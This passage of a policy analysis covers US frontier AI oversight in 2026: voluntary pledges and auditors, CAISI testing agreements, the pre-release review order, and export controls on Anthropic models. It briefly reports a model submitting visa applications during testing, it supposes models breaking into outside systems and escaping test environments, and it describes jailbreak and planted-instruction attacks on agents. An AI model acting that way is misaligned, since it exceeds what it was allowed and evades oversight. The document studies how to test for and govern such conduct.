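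The four layers do not specify who pays the auditors. Each company is to hire its own, so it will presumably pay, as companies do for financial audits. An auditor who wants to be rehired then has a reason to soften bad news. The layers also do not require anyone to publish the findings. Auditors report to the board committee, so the public could learn nothing from an audit that found serious faults, even though the signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology.

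Officials from the Super Intelligence Force met the six signatory companies on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI, and together they added some dates. The White House published the results on one of its social media accounts. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists five milestones, and the table adds what an outsider could check about each.

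| Deadline | What each company promised | What an outsider could check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company announces a team | Its size, and whether it can stop a test or release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names one | Qualifications, scope, access, and when the audit ends |
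| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement itself | How demanding the plan is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Only what the company publishes | Whether six companies will adopt six different minimums |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether the company confirms a meeting | Whether a company that misses the date has broken its word |

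The dates are a clear improvement on September, when there were none. By the first days of January, anyone will be able to ask each company for the name of its auditor. But the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could hire one in December and still have no findings a year later. The last promise is the weakest because each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company that tried and failed could say it had kept its word.

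Officials have also gone beyond the accord. In October a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. The incident prompted the task force's first "action" (Gold 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*), and within days the task force told developers to report such incidents. None of the four layers had required developers to report to the government. A company that signs a voluntary pledge should therefore expect officials to ask for more than the text requires when something goes wrong.

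### Is a pledge a first step or a substitute for law?

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but added that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the approach. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he said the only way to reduce the harm is through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives developers to make unsafe decisions. He argued that the public bears the consequences of those decisions. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, had taken a milder position in June. In the institute's *FLI President on the White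 House Executive Order* (2026), he called Trump's executive order on frontier models an important step but warned that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

Pascal's point about costs is strong. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers, the accord entitles the hospital to nothing, whereas a liability rule could make the developer pay. But liability usually works after the harm, and the law here is unsettled. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots. The case against OpenAI should help show whether existing computer-crime law covers a break-in that a model carried out on its own.

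A pledge and a law can work together. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and legislators could learn from a year or two of audits which controls work and what an audit costs, but only if somebody publishes the results. If the findings stay with six boards, Congress will know little more than it did in September 2026, and the companies will be able to cite the accord as a reason to delay legislation.

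Other governments have also tried pledges. Wang and colleagues mention voluntary codes from Canada and the G7, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies initially signed the Seoul commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu AI. They promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, so anyone could check then whether each had done so. But each company chose its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, so one with lax thresholds could keep the promise as easily as one with strict thresholds. The roadmaps due from the American signatories by 31 December 2026 could have the same weakness, because each company writes its own.

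### Rewriting a vague pledge

In the accord's third layer, a company promises that an independent auditor or evaluator will assess whether its controls are "operating as intended". A company could keep that promise with almost any audit. A checkable version needs an actor, a date, a measure and a published result. For the control that keeps models inside their test environments, it might read as follows (the figures are illustrative):

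> By 31 March 2027, the company will publish a report by an outside auditor on the controls that stop its models from reaching systems outside their test environments. The auditor will have had no part in designing those controls and will have done no other paid work for the company since 1 January 2025. The company will agree the fee before the work starts and pay it whatever the auditor finds. During February 2027, the auditor will stage 200 attempts by models to reach an outside system, without warning the monitoring team. The company aims to detect at least 190 of them within an hour. The report will give the number detected, describe what the auditor did not examine and list every serious fault that the company has not fixed. The company may remove technical details that would help an attacker, but it may not remove the numbers or change the conclusions.

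A journalist with no technical training could check part of this commitment on 1 April by looking for the report. This version also separates the promise to publish from the detection target. If the company detects only 170 attempts and publishes that number, it has missed its target but kept its promise to report. Without that separation, a company with bad results has a strong reason to publish nothing. A specific figure also makes consumer-protection law easier to apply, because the FTC can investigate whether the number is true.

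The strength of the evidence depends on the number of staged attempts. If the company detected all 200, its true rate of missed attempts could still be as high as about 1.5%. A standard approximation for tests with no failures divides 3 by the number of trials to get the upper limit at 95% confidence. With only 20 attempts, the limit would be 15%. The calculation assumes that the staged attempts resemble real ones. The auditor should therefore choose them, since the company could pick ones it knew it would catch.

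Precise commitments have drawbacks. A company may tune its monitoring to the staged attempts and neglect other dangers, so the auditor should vary the attempts every year. A figure that is demanding in 2027 may be too easy to meet by 2028, but the signatories could revise it at the regular meetings they have already agreed to hold. Desai warns that audits could become too expensive for smaller developers, which is a reason to match the number of tests to the risk.

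Some companies will also refuse to sign anything this specific, and a negotiator may have to choose between a vague pledge from six developers and a precise one from two. The negotiator could instead ask all six for something small that would be embarrassing to refuse, such as each publishing the name of its own auditor, the scope of the audit and the date the auditor will report.

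## Setting up government testing agreements

A testing agreement lets government scientists run their own experiments on a model, in some cases before any customer can use it. When a company has only signed a pledge, officials learn mostly what it chooses to tell them. Companies enter testing agreements voluntarily and can negotiate every term, so two agreements with the same title may give testers very different powers.

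### From two agreements to five

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Both were memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do and often give neither a right to sue. The institute planned to test each company's models and advise the company on how to make them safer.

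Both agreements survived the change of administration, but CAISI had renegotiated them by the time it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", but neither the spokesperson nor CAISI's announcement specified which terms had changed. The same month, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

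*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that every major American frontier developer now takes part in government testing. This does not include Meta, which CAISI's May announcement does not mention.

Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a bitter dispute with the rest of the government. The War Department had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, and two lawsuits were under way. The testing continued anyway, which is good evidence that officials can keep it separate from procurement, although the separation was incomplete. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. He had given up shares in Anthropic, his former employer, to take the job, but officials were still concerned about his ties to the company.

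CAISI draws on other agencies for expertise it lacks. It convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), set up in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. Evaluators from these agencies can join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. A weapons chemist at a national laboratory can judge whether a model's answer would really help someone make a chemical weapon, which a software engineer usually cannot.

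### The terms, from scope to termination

An agreement first has to define which models and dangers it covers. The 2024 agreements applied to major new models, so a developer could argue that a much-improved system was only an update. Negotiators can avoid that argument by tying the testing duty to a measured gain in ability, whatever the product's name. They can also include models that the company uses only internally. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but a security executive quoted in SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) points to another danger that tests of software can miss, an AI agent running a physical network such as a building's control system. The parties should therefore review the list of dangers every year.

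The form of access matters most, because refusals in the public version can hide what a model can do. Suppose testers set a model 100 hacking tasks. With its safeguards on, it refuses 90 and solves 6 of the other 10, but with the safeguards off it solves 55. An ordinary user would get the first result, while someone who defeated the safeguards or stole the model's weights could get the second.

Testers also need the public version, because it is the only one that can show how hard the safeguards are to defeat. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute several versions, from unprotected to fully protected, along with documentation of its defences. It said this wider access helped the testers find complex weaknesses.

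CAISI's agreements also support testing in classified settings, where evaluators can ask questions based on secret knowledge of weapons or ongoing attacks. But the company's engineers may lack the security clearance to read the results, which would prevent them from fixing the weaknesses found. The agreement should provide for an unclassified summary or for clearances for a few engineers. Since secrecy slows repair and publication, testers should use a classified setting only when the questions themselves are secret.

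NIST's announcement of the May agreements mentions no minimum testing period. A useful clause starts the testing period when the testers have a working model and its documentation, and pauses it if access fails. It also guarantees the testers notice of any major change to the model and time to repeat the important experiments. Otherwise, if the developer keeps training during the test, the findings may describe a system that nobody will ever use.

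Confidentiality terms have to protect both sides. The company wants to keep its designs secret, and everyone has an interest in keeping dangerous details out of public reports. The government also has to keep its test questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests for AI models, told FedScoop in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the general ability. If testers send questions through a developer's servers, the agreement should forbid the developer to store them or train on them.

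The clause on findings should specify who receives them and what the developer must do next. SecureWorld argues that people will judge CAISI more by whether its assessments change "what gets released and how" than by how many models it has evaluated. A developer could promise to answer each serious finding in writing within ten days, stating whether it has fixed the problem, plans to fix it or disagrees. The testers could then check any fixes.

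Governments, like companies, may want to suppress results. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials that open findings benefit future researchers, and asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His complaint suggests that CAISI had narrowed some reports before dropping them, or instead of dropping them. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

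A testing agreement can deny the developer a veto over publication, let the developer remove listed secrets, and set a date for a public summary. It offers weaker protection against the testers' own superiors blocking publication, because the company may have no reason to complain if the government breaks its promise to publish. To protect against that, a statute would have to require CAISI to publish.

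Finally, the agreement should set terms for ending it. Without a notice period, a developer could leave just before releasing its most dangerous model. Requiring sixty days' notice, a public announcement and the completion of any test already under way would make that harder. The government should also keep the right to use what it has already learned.

### What the tests have found

CAISI has published only a handful of reports from its more than 40 evaluations. One came directly from the early agreements. In December 2024 the American and British institutes reported on o1, an OpenAI model that they had tested before its full release. The American institute gave it 40 publicly available cybersecurity challenges. o1 solved 18 (45%), while the best of the earlier models used for comparison solved 14 (35%). Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that no other model in the comparison had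 solved. The report gave the public a figure that did not come from OpenAI, but with so few tasks, a lead of four is weak evidence of a general improvement in hacking.

CAISI's report of 30 September 2025 on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was broader. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. When the evaluators made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. The evaluators also tested the models as agents in a simulated environment, where they planted instructions to divert them from the user's task. The DeepSeek agents were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the planted instructions. The 8% figure does not show how the American models would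 fare against a determined attacker with a new technique.

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's agreement for this work, because anyone can download the company's models. It published another evaluation of a DeepSeek model on 1 May 2026. The public therefore has recent government findings about a foreign rival's models, while most findings from the tests negotiated with American developers remain private.

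Developers have disclosed some of the most useful results. Working with Anthropic, CAISI found ways to get past the company's safety mechanisms, including false claims about human review, and SecureWorld reports that Anthropic then patched the weaknesses. In September 2025, OpenAI gave a similar account of CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to the product and kept testing it after release. By combining ordinary software flaws with a way of misleading the agent, its experts showed that an attacker could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

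In both cases the testing led to a change in a product, which is what SecureWorld asks for. The companies also had strong reasons to cooperate, because the flaws threatened their customers and could be fixed without giving up a release.

CAISI also develops tests with outside companies. Under a cooperative research agreement announced in February 2025, Scale AI built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful ends. The government chose the subject, and Scale tested about 30 frontier models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern. The results are Scale's and not a government verdict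 on any model. Scale published them in October, months after CAISI had stopped publishing its own assessments.

### Capacity in Washington and London

CAISI is small for the work politicians expect of it. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If one specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for at most 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts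 CAISI could hire.

The Associated Press puts the UK AI Security Institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year. In 2025 the institute reported more than 100 technical staff. The British government founded it in 2023, and like CAISI it began as an AI safety institute. Transformer describes it as the government's primary office for overseeing frontier AI. It has also relied on developers to provide early access voluntarily, as CAISI has, partly through memoranda that also cover joint research.

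The British institute has published more about what it learns. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests of more than 30 models and shows that the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from about 10% in early 2024 to about 50% in 2025. Pooled results show the public how fast a danger is growing without exposing any one company's secrets, and CAISI could also publish pooled results even if its individual reports stay private. But Britain has few frontier developers, and the institute depends on American companies for the models that matter most, which a larger budget does not give it a stronger right to test.

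CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By October the centre had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought CAISI might gain influence and money. Both could happen, and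 a larger budget would do little for public trust if political staff decided which results to release.

### Can voluntary tests restrain a developer?

Developers can leave, as sceptics point out, but the government's other powers discourage this, and OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed when the terms changed. A company that wants to avoid scrutiny can more easily stay in the programme and deliver models late or withhold the less protected version. The answer to the sceptics therefore holds only if the agreement defines proper access and lets CAISI announce that a company has not provided it.

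Testers also depend on the developer's goodwill, and may soften a report to keep their access. Agreements with five companies reduce this danger, since CAISI would still have work if one company stopped cooperating. Identical terms would help more, because no company could then win easier treatment. The public successes don't settle whether testers soften reports, because they involved flaws that the companies wanted to fix. A dangerous ability that no patch removes would be a harder case. Developers also have commercial reasons to join. A security specialist quoted by SecureWorld observes that taking part signals responsibility and feeds demand for security products. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which is compatible with good testing but does not prove it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier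 AI Safety* (2026) proposes federally funded research centres as assessors for the separate reviews under Executive Order 14409, because they take no money from developers. CAISI could use these centres too.

Short access is a growing problem because improved safeguards take longer to break. The British institute compared two models released six months apart and measured how long its experts needed to find a jailbreak that worked across a whole category of biological misuse. They needed about 10 minutes for the first model and more than 7 hours for the second. At that rate, checking ten categories would take one expert nearly two working weeks, not counting the time needed to understand the system or test repairs. Testers can prepare their questions in advance and automate much of the work, but they still have to think of some new attacks themselves. The ChatGPT Agent case suggests that testing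 should start early and continue after release. Continued testing limits the harm from flaws that testers missed in a short window, provided that the developer can still withdraw or repair the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

The most serious gap is what happens after a bad result. NIST's description of the agreements refers to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no duty to delay a release. It makes sense to keep testing somewhat separate from enforcement, since developers may share more with scientists who cannot punish them. But the government can restrict models, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's in June. If the agreement does not describe how a finding leads to a decision, officials will invent a process under pressure. The newer federal framework has not publicly filled this gap. Rozen (2026) reports in *US finalizes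 voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that when the White House finalised its voluntary cyber tests in August, an official did not immediately explain how it would report the results.

Negotiators can close much of the gap without giving the testers a veto. They can agree beforehand which test result would require CAISI to notify a named official and the company to wait, say, 14 days while that official decides whether to use an existing legal power. If the official does nothing, the company may proceed. This gives the company a deadline to plan around and lets the public hold the official responsible for the decision.

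### A checklist of clauses

The numbers of days are illustrative.

| Clause | What to write down | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models covered by measured ability, including major updates and internal models; dangers reviewed yearly | A company labels a new model an update or uses it internally without testing |
| Access | The public version, a version with reduced safeguards, and documentation | Refusals hide what the model can do |
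| Classified work | When testers may use it, who holds clearances, and an unclassified summary | The company cannot repair a weakness because its engineers cannot read about it |
| Timing | At least 30 days from working access, with extra days for delays, and testing after release | Testers run out of time |
| Changes to the model | Notice of major changes and a right to repeat tests | The findings describe a model that the company never releases |
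| Secrecy of tests | No storing of test questions and no training on them | The model learns the test |
| Response to findings | A written answer within 10 days and a check of each repair | The company ignores the report |
| Serious results | A threshold set in advance, a named official and a 14-day wait | Nothing happens, or officials improvise |
| Publication | A dated public summary; the company may remove listed secrets but not conclusions | Either side buries bad news |
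| Equal treatment | The same published core terms for every developer | A favoured company gets an easier test |
| Independence | No payments from developers to testers, and disclosure of financial ties | Testers have a personal reason to be lenient |
| Exit | 60 days' notice, completion of current tests and a public announcement | A company leaves quietly before a risky release |

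## Reviewing models before release, and when voluntary review becomes compulsory

Under a testing agreement, government scientists examine a model and the developer decides when to release it. In a pre-release review, the developer also holds the model back while officials examine it, and may agree with them on who gets it first. The American version is formally voluntary, but within a month of creating it, the government had forced two Anthropic models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its models.

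### The steps in the June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as the Federal Register carries it, gave the Treasury, the War Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review with these steps:

1. Officials build a classified set of tests for advanced hacking abilities and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
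2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model has reached the threshold, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
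4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does, because the order doesn't limit the partners' head start. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March, its partners could have it by 31 March, and a public release in May would still be consistent with the order. The review also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside it.

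Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But Section 5 preserves agencies' existing statutory powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The version of the order that Trump declined to sign in May allowed the government 90 days of access. According to a summary by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, some in the industry had pushed for 14 days, and Trump reportedly pulled back after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut to 30 days a minor win for the industry and said the order was otherwise much the same. He noted that companies still feared a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

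### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that American officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch. It says that none of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

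Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower technique. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. This is Sacks's account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's.

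At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule against exports that carry an unacceptable risk of reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

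He did not explain what the models had done to create that risk. Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that a cloud service typically knows a customer's email and internet address, and that anyone can disguise their internet address with a cheap commercial tool. Officials may well have expected Anthropic to disable the models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that they wanted to block Fable for Americans too and used export law because it was the power they had.

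The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the technique was. Sacks said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's business depended on the outcome, but any competent laboratory could repeat the comparison.

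The government's account is much less detailed. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. He told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

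The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Lutnick exempted trusted partners listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, which Anthropic had withdrawn 18 days earlier, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July.

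By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique from the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming work. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, the case for removing the model is harder to understand, though CAISI has not published its own view.

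Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, dedicated research teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. Some of this continued earlier work. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had little room to bargain while its best product was offline, and its promises bind no other developer.

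### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Two weeks later, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which had not yet reached customers, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick, who discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

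OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In practice, OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers and the officials responded. The company called this a short-term step and said it should not become the long-term default.

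*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had not crossed the "Critical" cyber threshold, the highest in OpenAI's safety framework. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The government may have had a good reason to set a lower threshold, but it published neither the threshold nor the reason, so other developers could not tell whether they would get the same request for their next model.

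CAISI carried out further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI approval to release the model, and the company made it public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the source's description, saying in a statement carried by Axios' *Scoop* that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

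### A framework that few people have read

Officials met the order's 1 August deadline for finishing the framework. Three days later they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and those present agreed to it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not tell the public what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

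Most of what outsiders know comes from people close to that meeting. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gives the fullest account:

- The framework covers closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and present national-security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
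- Developers can hand over a model for up to 30 days, in a form as close as possible to the one they plan to launch.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer limits its own employees' use of it.
- Officials from several agencies run the review, with no single agency in charge.

The limit on employees may be the most useful of these terms, because companies often use new models internally for months before anyone outside sees them. But it seems to apply only during the review, so a developer could use a model freely until shortly before launch and only then submit it.

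Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Advance review therefore matters most for the models that the framework reportedly omits. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to give them to an American intelligence agency for secret tests. Ropes & Gray warns that even developers in friendly countries may face objections at home if they submit their models. American companies that publish open-weight models could take part, but Nolan found that they do not know whether they are allowed to. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models because these seem to have the government's approval.

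In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the text. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, they argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, since smaller and open-source companies were mostly absent from the preview. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the text was still unpublished. There was no sign of a public version by early December.

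At least one major model has gone through a review since the framework was finished. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he noted that the process was voluntary and added, "But we of course did it."

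Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. So a more capable model than GPT-5.6 apparently reached the public with less visible friction, perhaps because OpenAI had itself slowed the release to add safety testing, or perhaps because the review now works better. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know what officials looked for.

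### Voluntary review or de facto licensing?

De facto licensing exists when no law requires permission to release a model but developers wait for it in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the United States now has such a system. The think tank accepts that none of the government's steps would amount to licensing on its own, but argues that together they do, because officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It also argues that the controls on Anthropic act as a threat to every other developer.

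Critics on the right have reached the same conclusion. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules since Mythos. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects something more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules. Transformer, by contrast, thinks truly dangerous models probably do need government oversight. It calls the June directive the worst form of licensing because officials acted after the launch, without an agreed threshold or a formal testing process.

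Sacks reportedly helped to stop the May draft and has warned against abandoning the administration's pro-innovation strategy, but he also defended the controls on Fable as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. These positions are compatible if he objects to routine restrictions but accepts emergency ones. It would then matter who decides that there is an emergency, and on what evidence.

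The White House can point out that companies choose their own release dates and that no developer has to apply for anything. One test of that claim is what happens when a developer declines a request. Anthropic reportedly declined one in June, and the Commerce Department responded with a licence requirement. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit models if they do not follow the order's path. The critics' description is therefore accurate for the models that worry officials most, but this evidence doesn't show that every developer needs approval for every model.

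Even if the system is a form of licensing, the government may have been right to act. Officials can make a reasonable case for each of the system's main features.

Speed matters because an attacker can use a new hacking tool on the day it appears. A normal regulation can take months of drafting and public comment, whereas a letter to one company takes effect immediately. An official quoted by Transformer said the model should stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. A short delay lets defenders repair their software before attackers get the same tool. The need for speed does not explain why Anthropic had to wait to be given specific reasons after the letter had taken effect.

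Officials also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If they published the questions, developers could train on them, and attackers might learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But the administration has kept the whole framework private, including details it could publish without either risk, such as how long a review lasts, which official decides and how to contest a decision.

The argument for flexibility is that nobody can write a lasting definition of a dangerous model while abilities change every few months. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A fixed rule can become obsolete, but officials can revise a threshold every quarter and apply the same one to every company between revisions.

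Flexibility also makes abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one political party's national committee early access before an election, or holds back one company's model while allowing the release of a model from a rival in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the War Department was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and War Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June controls. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Even if the government acted entirely for security reasons, Anthropic and its customers could not confirm that from a private letter.

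### How far export-control law reaches

Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the June order an unprecedented use of these laws. The order's legality depends largely on what counts as an export. The Export Administration Regulations apply to goods, software and technology, and they also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law treats that as an export to Canada.

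The government could try to control a model's weights, its outputs or access to it. Rozenshtein considers the weights the easiest fit, because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive a closed model's weights, so controlling them would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might be needed to fix the safeguards.

An output could also count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. Most of Fable's answers contain no such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick named the models in his letter rather than any particular outputs.

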